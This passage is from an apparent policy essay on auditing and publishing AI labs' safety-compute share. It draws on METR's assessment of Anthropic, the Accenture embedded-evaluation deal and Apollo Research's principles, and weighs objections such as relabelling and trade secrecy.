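METR's first assessment was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but it used some of the data that a spending audit would need. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people a little over eleven weeks, or about half a person-year. METR interviewed about fifteen staff and reviewed internal data on training compute, headcount and AI use. A team of similar size could probably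 check a lab's safety share if the lab already had a usable log.

Readers might not see much of the evidence, though. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that might help competitors move faster. If it treated a spending audit the same way, METR might be able to confirm that 6% was about right without showing how Anthropic had sorted the borderline projects.

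METR still had some protection. It could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and Anthropic could not veto publication of METR's conclusions, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR partly disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

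METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting company that will also evaluate it from the inside, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. One of Anthropic's conditions for independence is that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

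The Accenture deal adds a number to an estimate of Anthropic's safety spending. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. The estimate should include only Anthropic's investment, which would be about $200 million a year if spread evenly. That is a quarter of the estimated annual rate at which Anthropic spent on safety compute in the first half of 2026. The investment belongs under payments to outsiders, except for any part that Anthropic spends on its own staff or compute. Anthropic has not yet spent this money, and its annual spending may be lower at first.

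The planned work consists of testing models and their safeguards, assessing alignment, and checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments. It does not include a spending audit. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, had claims about models in mind, but a claim like "6% of our R&D compute went to safety" is specific enough to test in the same way. Apollo Research also warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings don't influence the company's decisions.

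### Should labs have to publish a figure?

Relabelling is probably the most serious objection to a mandatory figure. If a law rewards a high safety share, companies will claim safety benefits for work they already do. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* accepts that a regulator would struggle to stop this, because the company knows far more about its projects than the regulator does and most research will probably mix safety with capabilities.

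It proposes making companies publish the research that counts towards a required minimum. A company that counted capabilities research towards the minimum would pay the full cost and share the benefits with every competitor. An auditor would mainly have to check that the company had published the work, which is much easier than judging the work's purpose.

Publication could also make safety research less relevant to the models a company actually runs, because researchers might avoid using the company's best code and algorithms in their experiments to keep them from leaking. AI Futures Project therefore allows exceptions, for example for code that would reveal a model's architecture. It would start with a minimum for safety of around 5% of all compute, low enough to do little harm even if companies used all of it on capabilities, and raise it to perhaps 25% if the system worked.

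By the earlier estimate, about 4.4% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to safety research. That is slightly below the starting minimum, and the share would have to grow nearly sixfold to reach 25%. The company might be even further from both targets, because only published research and compute donated to safety non-profits would count.

Companies would have much less reason to relabel work as safety if the law required them to publish a figure than if it set a minimum, because no level of safety spending would break the law. Some pressure would remain, since journalists would rank the labs. Legislators could reduce it by requiring a full breakdown of spending with each category defined, so that a company could not raise its safety share without visibly lowering another.

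Critics can also object that judging labs by their spending rewards expense rather than results. A lab would look worse if it made its safety experiments more efficient and better if it wasted compute. This is a good reason not to use the figure as a grade, but a weaker reason not to publish it. Companies already report their total research and development expense, and investors don't assume that the highest spender has the best products.

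Regulators could try to measure safety directly. AI Futures Project would ideally have independent assessors estimate the risk each company poses, with a legal maximum, because this would reward only the measures that make AI safer. But it warns that such estimates are subjective, that companies would pressure the assessors, and that a government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. The share of compute used for safety is a cruder measure, but it is easier to verify and to apply equally to every company.

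The full split also shows where additional safety compute comes from. In Gan's economic model, taking compute from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capabilities research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time but also delays the benefits to customers. Two labs could therefore both raise their safety share from 4% to 10% with different effects, which a safety figure alone would not show.

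Finally, labs can object that compute figures are trade secrets. Anthropic considers compute and training information too commercially sensitive to share publicly. The concern is reasonable for a detailed report every two weeks. If the share of compute a lab used for capabilities jumped from 64% to 75% in two weeks, competitors could guess that it had started a large training run.

Labs have recently chosen to publish data that looks at least as sensitive as a safety share. In November 2026, OpenAI released the record of its pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded with Anthropic's own record and noted that labs rarely share this kind of data. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that more openness would return labs to their earlier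 practice. OpenAI published the architecture and training recipe of GPT-3 in 2020, and Google published detailed results in 2022 on how compute and data affect a model's abilities. A safety share reveals far less about how to build a model than any of these.

A yearly average, published a few months late, would avoid most of the trade-secret problem because it would not show when a training run began. It would be frequent enough for a budget estimate, though too slow for enforcing a limit on capabilities research.
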